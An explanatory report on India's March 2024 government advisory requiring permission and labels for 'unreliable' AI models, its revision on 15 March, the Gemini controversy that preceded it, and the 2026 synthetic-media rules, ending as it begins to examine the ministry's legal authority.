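# MediaNama's reporting on India's March 2024 AI advisory and its revision

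## What did the ministry ask of AI companies on 1 March 2024?

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a two-page advisory, a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. It dealt mostly with AI. In the sentence that caused most of the trouble, the ministry said companies could offer "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and a label warning that the output might be wrong. The ministry dropped the demand for permission on 15 March.

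The full wording of the letter comes from an unofficial transcript, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The transcript's permission clause matches word for word the quotation in an early newspaper report, Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*.

MediaNama, an online publication on Indian technology policy that Nikhil Pahwa founded in 2008, regularly covers government letters of this kind. Nieman Lab's *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?* (2015) likened it to one part TechCrunch and two parts Business Insider, with a healthy dose of policy analysis. A speaker biography at Publishing Next, an Indian publishing conference, lists its readers as industry decision makers, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors. Pahwa, its editor, also led the SaveTheInternet.in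 campaign for net neutrality and co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group. The evidence on the advisory itself comes from its text and from newspapers, news agencies and law firms, not from MediaNama's articles.

### Intermediaries and their legal shield

The ministry addressed "intermediaries or platforms". India's main law on online services, the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), defines "intermediary". Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* paraphrases the definition as a business that handles electronic records for someone else, such as a telecom operator, a cloud host or a shopping site. It adds that the IT Act does not explicitly define "platform".

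Section 79 of the IT Act, the "safe harbour", protects intermediaries from liability for what other people post. If a user uploads a video that defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user, but the video site is protected if it meets certain conditions. It must carry out the "due diligence" duties in the Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules), such as telling users what they may not post, and it must take the video down when a court orders it to. If the site ignores the order, it loses the protection and has to defend itself in court, though it is not automatically liable for defamation.

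A chatbot fits this scheme badly because its answers come from the company's own model, not from an outside user. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024) pointed out that the IT Rules do not explicitly include AI models in their definition of an intermediary. The question was still open in July 2026, when, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament that a chatbot's status depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs.

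### From deepfakes to Gemini

The ministry had been writing to platforms for months before March 2024, mainly about deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video). Hindustan Times counted two letters, dated 6 and 7 November, two advisories, dated 21 February and 26 December, and at least three meetings between ministers and technology companies. The December advisory told social media platforms to follow the existing IT Rules when dealing with deepfakes, according to an ANI report on NDTV. The ministry gave them one week to comply and report back. Hindustan Times could not establish whether they did.

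Sources differ on that advisory's date. *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, dates it to 23 December 2023. The ministry's own March letter and *India’s foray into regulating AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, both date it to 26 December, so the 23rd appears to be a mistake.

Hindustan Times reported on 6 January that the ministry might amend the IT Rules to define deepfakes and to make platforms remind users every 15 days of what they may not post. On 14 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, told the paper that no deepfake amendments would come before the general election. He said changes on algorithmic bias might follow in the government's third term if a planned new law took too long. About two weeks later the ministry addressed both deepfakes and algorithmic bias in an advisory, which it can send without amending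 the rules.

Between the interview and the advisory came the row over Gemini, Google's chatbot. A journalist asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist and posted the result on X. The Wire, an Indian news site, summed up the answer as a yes, but the words it quotes are more guarded: Modi had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". What angered the journalist was the contrast. Gemini had given no clear answer to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to the PTI agency story in Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?*

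Chandrasekhar replied within twelve hours. In Udayavani's version of the PTI story, *Is Modi fascist?* (2024), dated 23 February, he said the answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" of the IT Rules and also violated several provisions of the criminal code.

The legal basis for that serious charge was weak. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven categories of content, including impersonation and patently false information, and requires intermediaries to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their users from posting them. Hindustan Times could not tell which category Gemini's answer fell into. The Wire argued that a sentence reporting what some experts have said about a politician is a statement of fact, and found it hard to see how the rule applied. The rule also concerns what users post, and Gemini's user had only asked a question.

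The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* quotes Google's reply, in which a spokesperson said that the company had worked quickly on the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics. A week later, the ministry used a similar word, "unreliable", for the models that needed its permission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, said at an event the following Monday that racial and other biases "will not be tolerated".

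Indian products had similar weaknesses. Hindustan Times asked the Modi question to Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian company Ola. Krutrim said its knowledge was limited, but gave detailed answers to similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler. Its answers at launch had also been full of errors and fabrications, and Internet Governance Project remarked that this got far less attention than Gemini's failings.

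The advisory came shortly before an election. The schedule printed alongside The Hans India's *Relief for IT platforms!* listed voting in seven phases from 19 April and results on 4 June. Chandrasekhar was a candidate for the ruling party, the BJP, by the time the advisory became news. This does not prove that the Gemini answer caused the advisory, since the March letter continues correspondence about deepfakes that was already under way. But nothing in the reported December instructions resembles the permission clause, and JSA and the Internet Governance Project both link the new letter to the Gemini row.

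### The advisory, clause by clause

The letter went out on a Friday evening under the name of Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group. He wrote in the opening lines that he was sending it because intermediaries were failing in their due diligence under the IT Rules. He did not name Gemini or any other product.

**Unlawful content.** Platforms had to ensure that AI models and algorithms on their services did not let users post or share anything unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b), or break the IT Act in any other way. This went further than the rule, which requires platforms only to make reasonable efforts. The clause concerns what users do with AI, so it fits a person who fakes a candidate's speech with a voice generator much better than it fits a chatbot's answer to a question.

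**Bias and elections.** The ministry asked platforms to make sure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process", whether through AI or otherwise. This clause came closer to the ministry's complaint about Gemini. Read literally, it covers search rankings and news feeds as well as chatbots. The ministry cited no rule for it and did not say what counts as bias. No language model meets a standard that forbids "any bias", because these models learn from what people wrote, including their biases.

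The advisory's permission clause applied to "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, large language models (the systems behind chatbots), generative AI, software and algorithms. A company had to get the government's explicit permission and also label the output with its "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability".

Which models needed permission depends largely on two adjectives that, as JSA noted, the ministry did not define. The wording of the required label suggests a broad reading. If unreliability is inherent in what these models produce, then all of them are unreliable and need permission. A narrower reading would cover only laboratory prototypes that a company has put online too early. The clause also covers a model's "use" and "availability", with no exception for products already on the market. Since the ministry wanted compliance "with immediate effect", a cautious lawyer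 at a company whose chatbot already had Indian users would have had to ask whether to switch it off until the government answered.

The letter does not specify whom the company should ask, and it contains no application form, criteria or time limit for a decision. Mondaq's legal commentary *Navigating MeitY’s Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* mentions a proposal that developers might have to demonstrate or stress-test their product after applying, but the letter does not mention this. It also does not exempt small companies, though Chandrasekhar said within days that startups did not have to apply.

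The ministry required a label warning users that AI output could be wrong, and suggested a consent popup as a way to give the same warning. Its advisory says a popup "may be used" for this, but several summaries describe the popup as compulsory. Internet Governance Project, for example, wrote that platforms had to build it in.

Platforms had to warn users, including in their terms of service, that if they dealt in unlawful information, the platform could remove the material or suspend or close their account, and they could be punished under the law. Hindustan Times traced this requirement to Chandrasekhar's meetings with the industry in November and December.

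The ministry asked services that let people create or alter text, audio or video to label any result that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, or to embed "a permanent unique metadata or identifier" in it. Metadata here means information stored in the file. Hindustan Times pointed out that the ministry did not define "deepfake".

How much the marker had to reveal is unclear, because the sentence joins its items with "or" and then "and". It could mean that the marker need only show that a given company's software made the content. It could also mean that the marker must identify the user and the content's "creator or first originator" as well, so a company would have to tie each image or clip to a person. Hindustan Times and JSA both read it the second way. The newspaper added that "first originator" meant the source of the synthetic content, not the first sender of a message that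 spreads on WhatsApp. The distinction matters to users because an identifier that leads back to an account can expose a satirist as easily as a fraudster, while a notice that a picture is AI-made doesn't expose anyone.

The ministry warned intermediaries, platforms and users that they could be prosecuted under the IT Act and other criminal laws for breaching the IT Act or the IT Rules. News reports, such as *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* from Inc42, a site that covers Indian startups, tended to describe prosecution as a penalty for ignoring the advisory. Under the letter's wording, however, a company that launched a model without permission would face prosecution only if it also broke the Act or the Rules. Whether either supports a permission requirement became a separate dispute.

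Every intermediary had to comply with the advisory immediately and send the ministry an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, by 16 March. The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March.

### Who received it, and who could read it

The letter was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", a category that covers a vast number of businesses in India, but it seems to have been sent to only a few. Reports differ on which ones. Lokmat Times wrote that the advisory went to generative AI companies such as Google and OpenAI. Inc42 named eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google with YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft with LinkedIn, and ShareChat. It added that Adobe, Krutrim and the Indian AI company Sarvam AI had received nothing. However, that list comes from an article on the revised advisory of 15 March, and Mondaq also connects the eight companies with the revision.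 The ministry probably wrote to much the same firms both times, since Inc42 describes the revision as a change to an earlier letter to the largest social media companies, but no list specific to 1 March confirms this.

The ministry did not publish the letter when it sent it. TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* was based on a copy its reporters had seen. DataGuidance's *India* (2024) reports that two Khaitan & Co lawyers said on 12 March that the text was still not on the ministry's website. By then, eleven of the fifteen days that companies had to respond had passed. An Indian startup that had received no letter therefore had to work out from press reports and ministers' posts on X whether "all intermediaries" included it.

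## Why did startups object, and how did ministers narrow the demand?

Criticism spread on X over the first weekend. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, posted "Bad move by India" on Sunday 3 March (Beebom, *AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval; What are the Implications?*). Martin Casado, an American technology investor, wrote "What a travesty" (CoinGeek, *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*). Another user called the advisory India's "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi marched against in 1930 (Deccan Herald, *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term*, 2024).

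Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI had built Dhenu, a language model for agriculture, was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases. He called the news "terrible and demotivating after working 4 years full time" on AI for Indian farming, according to Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar*.

Founders also feared that requiring approval would leave the market to the largest companies. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, reported their complaint that only giant corporations could afford the testing and the approval process, and Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, recorded the same fear. The fear is reasonable, because an application takes up about as much of lawyers' time at a company with ten employees as at one with ten thousand. A startup with one product and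 a few months' money also can't wait as long for an answer as Google, which has income from other products.

Nobody could estimate the cost of approval because the ministry had not described the procedure, but data protection law offered founders a comparison. Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024) reports that founders at a roundtable the firm hosted in Bengaluru on 5 March complained that having to appoint a data protection officer was a huge cost even for companies unlikely to harm anyone. The Internet Governance Project saw a risk of a new "licence raj", the system of industrial permits that India largely abolished in 1991.

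### Testing a model that keeps changing

The term "under-testing" doesn't fit chatbots well, because developers keep testing and changing them after release. They test a model before release, then watch where it goes wrong with real users and change it. They may train it on new examples, rewrite the hidden instructions it receives with each question, or put a newer model behind the same name. Any of these changes can spoil answers that were previously right, so they have to test again.

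The Internet Governance Project thought advance approval was poorly suited to technology that changes as fast as AI, and Deccan Herald reported the same doubt among the advisory's critics. If permission covered only the version of a chatbot that the ministry approved, the company would have to apply again after every update, but if it also covered later versions, the government would be approving models it had never examined. A regulator could require a new application only after a major change, but that would take a definition of "major", which the ministry did not provide.

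A permit system could also slow down repairs. Google said it had worked quickly to fix Gemini after the answer about Modi. The permission clause, read strictly, would have covered the corrected Gemini as another model under test, so Google would have had to leave the faulty version up or switch it off while seeking permission to replace it.

### What a small firm would have had to do

An imaginary six-person company in Pune wants to answer tenants' questions in Marathi. It downloads an open model, which the developer lets anyone copy and alter. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on a few thousand questions and answers about rent and eviction, and puts the result on its website as a chatbot. Nobody sends the company the advisory, so it learns about it from the news.

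A startup first had to work out whether the advisory covered it. Its chatbot might not count as an intermediary, and the law does not define "platform". Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory* lists the missing definition first among its nine concerns. It draws on conversations with developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts in The Fifth Elephant, a technology community. The people consulted also could not tell whether a company that had received no letter still owed the ministry a status report.

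A company that plays safe must next judge whether its model is "under-testing" or "unreliable". The original developer may have tested the open model thoroughly, but fine-tuning changes a model's answers, so those results are weak evidence that the fine-tuned version is reliable. The AI newsletter item *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI* took the clause to cover models "their developers consider unreliable or still in testing". That reading would let the company decide for itself, but the ministry did not write that, and officials might disagree with a company that declared its own model reliable.

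There was no application form, so the company would have had to write its own letter, presumably describing the model, its training data and how often it makes mistakes about tenancy law. It might also have had to demonstrate or stress-test the chatbot if the proposal Mondaq mentions had gone ahead.

The company would probably have written to Sandip Chatterjee, the official who signed MeitY's letter and gave his phone number and email address at the bottom. Hasgeek's contributors wanted to know which body or channel to use.

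The ministry also set no standard for judging the application. If the chatbot answered 93 of 100 test questions correctly, it might be better than any free advice a tenant could otherwise get, but one of the seven wrong answers might lead to somebody losing their home. The ministry did not set a pass mark or say whether it would count factual errors, biased answers or politically awkward ones. Hasgeek lists the lack of any standard for bias, discrimination or electoral integrity as a separate concern. If an official had refused permission, the company would have had no published test to cite in arguing that the refusal was wrong. In the meantime, it would have had to take the chatbot offline or leave it up without permission.

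### Chandrasekhar's post

The ministers responded on Monday 4 March. The Indian news agency ANI reported Chandrasekhar's post on X at 12:35, in a story carried by Lokmat Times, and The Wire (2024) reproduced the post. Chandrasekhar wrote that the advisory "needs to be understood" and was "aimed at the Significant platforms". He said that seeking permission was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups". He also wrote that the advisory targeted "untested AI platforms", and he called the process of permission, labelling and consent an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers".

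Desai called it a "good start" and asked the government to define a startup by revenue and number of users. The lack of a definition was the main gap, since the ministry's letter does not distinguish between companies by size and the post gave no threshold.

The IT Rules do contain one category based on size, the "significant social media intermediary", with more than 5 million users in India. Hindustan Times and AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) both said Chandrasekhar seemed to mean this category. But it fits chatbots badly, because it covers services that "primarily or solely" enable interaction between users, whereas someone using ChatGPT is talking to a machine. Hindustan Times could not tell whether Gemini would fall under the advisory merely because its parent company also owns YouTube. On this reading, Gemini might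 have escaped the demand for permission, even though it had caused the row. Beebom took "large platforms" to include Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which is more likely what the minister meant but doesn't match the category in the IT Rules.

The term "startup" is no clearer, because a company can be both young and large. AZB & Partners pointed out that some startups have very large numbers of users. Participants in the Bengaluru roundtable said the post had left unicorns (startups worth over a billion dollars) confused, because they are technically large platforms too. The Pune company would not have needed to worry, at least until its chatbot became popular.

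The scope of the exemption for startups is also unclear. The first half of Chandrasekhar's sentence suggests that the whole advisory was for significant platforms. The second half exempts startups only from seeking permission, so they would still have to provide the labels, the warnings to users and the 15-day report. An exemption would not have helped a startup that rents its model from a larger company. If OpenAI had needed permission for a new model, its Indian customers would have had to wait too.

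Chandrasekhar's word "untested" narrowed the demand less obviously. The ministry had written "under-testing / unreliable". A model in a public trial is under testing but hardly untested. He also left out "unreliable", which could apply to every chatbot. In a second post, which Sinha quotes, he referred to "lab level /undertested" platforms. This suggests the narrow reading of the clause, in which the government wanted to see prototypes before the public did. Far fewer companies would have had reason to worry if the ministry had said that in the letter.

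The "insurance policy" claim is the weakest part of the post, because the ministry's letter does not promise an approved company any protection from lawsuits. Hindustan Times asked whether users could sue the government instead, since it would have permitted the model. Labels are easier to defend as insurance, because someone who has read that a chatbot makes mistakes will find it harder to argue that the company misled them.

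The Decoder's *India tightens regulation of AI models from major tech platforms* reports Chandrasekhar's argument more fully. He said platforms already face legal consequences if they enable or directly distribute illegal content, and that labels and consent reduce that risk. He added that nobody should confuse the public internet with a sandbox, a closed setting for trying out new products. These points give a company good reasons to warn its users, but they don't explain why it should also need a permit.

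### Vaishnaw's exceptions

Vaishnaw, the senior minister, spoke at an event in New Delhi the same day. In Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024), another ANI story, he called the advisory "necessary for the safety of the democratic process" and told developers to test a model properly and "implement it only after testing". The Wire reported that he said the advisory was not a "regulatory framework" but advice to "test your model before launching".

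The letter requires permission but contains no instruction to test anything. A company whose model still made mistakes after months of careful testing would have done what Vaishnaw asked, but could still have needed the government's approval under the letter. The permission clause also does not read like advice, since it says that use of these models "must" have explicit permission. JSA understood both ministers to be saying that the advisory was not binding. Whether advisories are binding still matters to companies because an official said in August 2026 that the ministry might bring in a rule requiring intermediaries to comply with them, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

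Vaishnaw also said the advisory would not apply to healthcare or agriculture, but the letter exempts no sector. Reports of what he said it would cover differ slightly. ANI reported him saying it applied to models "being posted on social media platforms", which would include a developer whose model appears on someone else's site. The Wire, quoting the business site Moneycontrol, reported him saying it would apply to the platforms themselves. ChatGPT, which people mostly use through OpenAI's own website and app, could fall outside both descriptions. Yet Hindustan Times named Adobe, which makes image-editing software, among the recipients of the March 1 letter.

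The healthcare exemption makes sense if the ministry was mainly worried about political speech and misinformation, as the timing also suggests. Otherwise, exempting healthcare from a policy about unreliable AI is odd, because a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong can do more harm than one that insults a politician.

The two ministers' exceptions were also inconsistent with each other. A hospital chain with millions of patients might have needed permission for its chatbot under Chandrasekhar's size test but not under Vaishnaw's sector test. The sector test was also unclear for a farming chatbot on WhatsApp, which falls under both agriculture and social media. Nachiappan concluded that the clarifications had "muddied the waters further".

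### The case for checking models first

The government had a real problem. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, on 2 February, Chandrasekhar said India had 850 million internet users and that he expected 1.2 billion by 2026. He said the government wanted the benefits of the technology but was aware of growing harm from misinformation and deepfakes. Voting was due to start in April, and a check before release is one of the few measures that can work in time, because a court order to remove a fake recording of a candidate could easily come after people had voted.

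Vaishnaw was also right that companies had released models too early. He said many had later apologised for not testing them completely. Google, the obvious example, had apologised to the Indian government over Gemini, according to CoinGeek, and had paused the chatbot's image generator after it distorted the ethnicity and gender of historical figures.

Testing can reduce mistakes such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date. It does much less to prevent deliberate fakes, because a well-tested voice generator will imitate a candidate better than a bad one. The ministry's request for labels on synthetic content addressed this problem more directly than the permission clause did. A permit system run by ministers could also make an election less fair. Chandrasekhar was standing for the BJP, and his ministry would have decided which chatbots could answer voters' questions about his party's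 leader.

Most of the critics wanted some rules. Hasgeek's contributors agreed that existing measures were not stopping deepfakes from spreading and asked for better security, balanced against privacy and free speech. The 20 founders, investors, lawyers and policy advisers at the roundtable all called the advisory a knee-jerk response, but some wanted rules graded by risk, and some wanted certification with specific checklists. The investors said that a basic level of certainty made it easier to invest.

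### Up to 14 March

The posts and interviews did not settle what companies had to do by 16 March, when their reports were due. Lawyers at the roundtable said ministers' statements do little to calm people when the original text is ambiguous. Hasgeek's contributors did not know whether Chandrasekhar's posts had any legal force, since the ministry had not officially announced what was in them. They asked the ministry to extend the deadline, issue an official clarification and hold continuous public consultations with startups, developers, lawyers and social scientists. They also asked it to reconsider the compliance clause until enforceable regulations were in place.

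MediaNama held a briefing on the advisory on 12 March. That day, Khaitan & Co was still waiting to see how the government would interpret "un-tested" and "unreliable", and noted that "significant platforms" had no clear definition.

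## What did the revised advisory of 15 March change?

The ministry replaced the advisory on the evening of Friday 15 March, the day before companies' status reports were due. The new version dropped the status report and the requirement for permission, but kept most of the rest. The ministry seems to have written it in a hurry, since the text quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* (2024) says it was issued "in suppression of" the old advisory, presumably meaning "supersession". The December advisory on deepfakes did not change, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

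Law firms' summaries of the revision disagree in places, and some present points from the ministry's 1 March letter as new. The table compares that letter with the second, as newspapers and lawyers quote and describe it.

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for offering a model | Government permission and a label warning of errors | The label only |
| Models covered | "Under-testing / unreliable" | "Under-tested/unreliable", and "further development on such models" |
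| Way of warning users | A consent popup, as an option | A consent popup or an equivalent, as options |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | The same, plus other laws in force |
| Marker on possible deepfakes | Points to the company's software, or to the user and the "first originator" | Points to the company's software, and to the user or computer resource behind any later change |
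| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Warning to users about unlawful content | In the terms of service, among other places | Unchanged |
| Prosecution | Possible for breaching the IT Act or IT Rules | Unchanged in substance |
| Start | Immediately | Immediately |

### Labels without permission

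The revised advisory dropped the requirement for permission but kept the one for labels. The law firm Saraf and Partners described the main change as permission "replaced with mere labeling requirements", but the ministry had already asked for labels on 1 March. The wording also became weaker. Under the 1 March advisory, companies "must" have permission and a label, while in the new sentence, which Deccan Herald quotes, they "should" offer such models only with a label.

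Under the revised advisory, the imaginary company in Pune could put a warning above the chat window that the answers may be wrong and launch the same afternoon, instead of waiting for approval from an official in Delhi.

The ministry also changed "under-testing" to "under-tested" in its description of the models. A chatbot that its developers keep testing is always "under-testing", even once it has had enough tests to no longer be "under-tested". The new word is better for companies and fits Chandrasekhar's explanation that he had laboratory-level products in mind, but the ministry did not say how much testing is enough. The change may not matter much in practice, because "unreliable" stayed in the sentence, and IPRMENTLAW (2024), a legal news site, wrote that the clause still seemed to cover every AI model.

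Two smaller edits to the same sentence got little attention. The ministry added "further development on such models", which most naturally means versions that someone has fine-tuned or built upon. Under the first letter, the Pune company could have argued that it had merely adapted a model someone else had tested, but the new wording made that argument harder. The ministry also dropped the word "use" and the phrase "Indian Internet", which IAPP lists among the undefined terms that had confused companies. The new sentence covers only models that companies make available to users in India, so a firm running an experimental model internally has less to worry about.

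The change to the popup is minor. The ministry had written on 1 March that a popup "may be used", so adding "or equivalent mechanisms" only gave companies more options. IPRMENTLAW was still unsure whether the small print under ChatGPT's text box, which warns of mistakes, would count as equivalent. If a popup is only one option, the small print should be enough, provided that users can see it. JSA objected instead that a consent popup is meant to obtain consent, whereas the ministry wanted users to know that the output might be wrong.

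### Other laws in force

The revision was stricter than the original on unlawful content, at least on paper. Platforms now had to make sure that AI on their services did not let users break "other laws in force", as well as the IT Act and Rule 3(1)(b). JSA and Saraf and Partners both list this as a wider definition of unlawful content, and AZB & Partners called the result "expansive to say the least".

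The new wording expands the advisory less than it appears to. According to AZB & Partners' summary, Rule 3(1)(b) includes information that violates any law in force, so the 1 March advisory already covered a fake video that broke election law. The new wording probably adds something only where a user breaks a law without posting anything, for example by using a chatbot to plan a fraud.

IPRMENTLAW raised a more practical problem with both versions. It is unclear whether a platform has let a user "upload" unlawful content when the user types an unlawful request into a chatbot. The company can refuse to answer, but it cannot control what people type or stop them from posting screenshots of its answers elsewhere.

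The revised advisory kept the clause on bias and elections but still did not define its terms, so each company would have to set its own standard, as AZB & Partners noted. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a factual statement about a political leader could threaten the electoral process. The dispute over Gemini had raised more or less the same question, and the ministry did not use the revision to settle it.

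### Who changed the picture?

Lawyers disagree most about the marker on synthetic content. JSA wrote that the ministry had extended the first letter's demand, so that the marker now had to identify both the first creator and whoever altered the content later. *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent* (Khan, 2024) quotes a passage with the words "creator or first originator" as part of the revised advisory.

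Khan's passage matches the letter of 1 March word for word, so it probably comes from that letter, not the revised advisory. IPRMENTLAW and AZB & Partners don't mention a first originator when they describe the new clause. In their accounts, the marker shows that a company's software made or altered the content, and if a user changes the content, the metadata should identify the user or the computer resource that made the change. Udayavani (2024), which carried the news agency's copy, also quotes the clause about identifying whoever or whatever made a change. Saraf and Partners' summary refers to changes in the metadata rather than the content.

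If IPRMENTLAW and AZB & Partners are right, the revision was somewhat better for privacy. Someone who made a satirical clip and didn't change it afterwards would no longer need a name attached to it. For later changes, the word "or" seems to let a company identify the software instead of the person.

Complying in full seems difficult, though. Suppose a user makes a picture with one company's image generator, downloads it and alters the face in another company's editor. The first company can't record that change because it no longer has the file. The second could add its own marker, but only if its software supports one. AZB & Partners also warned that watermarks are easy to remove, and that the ministry had not said which kinds of label or watermark it would accept.

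### What the ministry left alone

The ministry had already warned of prosecution on 1 March, although JSA lists that warning among the changes. The first letter was also addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", although JSA wrote that the revision extended the duties from large platforms to all intermediaries. The limit to large platforms came from Chandrasekhar's post. AZB & Partners observed that the ministry had put none of the ministers' clarifications into the new text. The ministry also did not define a startup, despite two weeks of complaints about the missing definition. The startup exemption mattered less once nobody needed permission, but a literal reader would conclude that the smallest firm now had to give its users the same labels and warnings as Google did.

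The revised advisory still required companies to comply immediately, but they no longer had to report that they had done so. This removed the ministry's simplest way of checking whether they had complied.

### Eight recipients

The ministry sent the revision to eight companies, named in Business Today (2024). Khan describes them as significant social media intermediaries, but adds that the advisory applies to all intermediaries that use AI. The recipients include Google and Microsoft, which make large AI models, but not OpenAI, whose chatbot is the best known. The ministry seems to have used its mailing list for social media companies, even though much of the letter was about AI models.

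Mondaq reported that the ministry had dropped the permission requirement for everyone except the eight recipients. The sentence Deccan Herald quotes contains no such exception, and the other law firms all say the requirement was removed. Mondaq's version may combine the list of recipients with Chandrasekhar's earlier statement that only large platforms had to apply for permission.

As with the first letter, early reports depended on copies, though a copy was easier to find than it had been two weeks earlier. Inc42 relied on Moneycontrol, which had reviewed one, and IPRMENTLAW posted a PDF on its website. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* (2024) says the ministry released the text, but that does not establish whether it appeared on the ministry's own site immediately.

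### Relief and remaining doubts

The law firm AZB & Partners called the removal of the permission clause a relief for companies that offer AI models in India, and said it was presumably a response to industry concerns. The Singapore research institute ISAS (2024) saw a change of tactics, with the government leaving companies to balance innovation against risk but still asking them to guard against deepfakes.

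Business Today was less enthusiastic, writing that the obligations "remain the same but the language has been toned down". That is fair about most of the obligations but understates the loss of the permission clause. JSA thought compliance would remain difficult because nobody knew how to measure whether a model was unreliable or under-tested. Saraf and Partners said officials seemed to expect companies to treat the advisory as compulsory even if it might not be enforceable, and that its vague terms left its reach unclear.

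These doubts are less serious than the earlier ones. Under the first letter, a company that misjudged whether its model was "unreliable" might have launched a product without a permit. Under the second, it would only have left out a warning, and it could avoid that risk by putting the warning on every product. The clause on bias is harder to deal with, because adding a warning does not satisfy it.

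The ministry built on the letter of 15 March in a later advisory on removing prohibited content, which cited it, according to Mondaq. The revision was therefore not treated as a stopgap for the election. The letter could gain force if the ministry adopts the proposal in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) to make compliance with its advisories part of due diligence.

### From advice to rules

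The request to label synthetic content became law almost two years later. On 22 October 2025 the ministry published draft amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information", its term for content made or altered with software to look real. The draft mainly required such content to carry labels and embedded metadata, according to JSA (2026).

This time the ministry specified that the label had to cover 10 per cent of the visual area. It also asked for comments before acting, which it had not done in March 2024. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights group that works with video, submitted alternative wording for several of the draft rules and cited European Union and California laws as models.

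The final rules came on 10 February 2026 and took effect on 20 February, giving platforms ten days to prepare. In MediaNama's *MeitY Notifies New Amendments to IT Rules to Regulate Synthetic Media*, Bansal (2026) reported that the rules explicitly brought synthetic content, including deepfakes, into the due diligence framework.

The ministry had replaced the 10 per cent requirement with a "prominent" label, according to Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. It had also narrowed the definition to exclude routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. In Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt's AI Deepfake Crackdown*, a JSA partner said the final version concentrated on misleading content rather than everything an algorithm had created or altered.

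Nishith Desai Associates (2026) set out the main duties. An intermediary must not let people use its tools to generate prohibited kinds of synthetic content, and must label the permitted kinds prominently. Significant social media intermediaries must also ask users to declare whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answer and make sure synthetic content has a label. Free Press Journal described visible labels and embedded metadata as alternatives. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament in August 2026 that intermediaries must provide both, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). His account is safer to rely on, though Singh adds that the metadata is required only where possible.

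The ministry also cut the deadline from 36 hours to three for removing unlawful content after an official order. Singh's August 2026 article presents the shorter deadline as a proposal, but Prasada had told Parliament the day before that it already applied.

In 2024 the ministry "advised" companies to label content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, so a company had to guess how someone might misuse a picture to decide whether to label it. Under the 2026 rules, labelling depends mainly on whether the content looks real, which is easier to judge from the picture itself. The 2024 clause covered services that let people create or alter content, but now the largest platforms must also check what users upload from elsewhere. A platform that fails to comply can lose safe harbour.

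These rules do not include the other label of March 2024, the warning that a model's output may be wrong. The definition of synthetic content, as Singh gives it, covers audio, pictures and video but not text, which the 2024 clause had included. So in 2026 a cloned voice reading out Gemini's answer about Modi could need a label, but the written answer would not.

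## Did the ministry have the legal power to demand this?

The ministry probably had no power to require its permission to launch AI models. It named no provision that gave it this power, and none of the likely ones does. Other parts of the advisory had a firmer legal basis because they repeated duties that intermediaries already had. No court ruled on the permission clause before the ministry dropped it, so the arguments about its legality come from lawyers and researchers.

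### Looking for a power to approve models

A ministry can impose legal duties only within limits set by Parliament, as Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, National Law University Delhi's comments on a later proposal. Sinha found that the March 1 advisory did not specify which law allowed the ministry to demand approval. In *Analysis*, an article for the law firm PSA, Tripathy (2024) noted that the ministry referred often to rule 3 of the IT Rules but cited no specific provision as its authority.

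Indian courts generally uphold an order that cites the wrong provision, or none, if the power exists somewhere in the law, so the omission alone doesn't invalidate the demand. That power might exist in any of four places.

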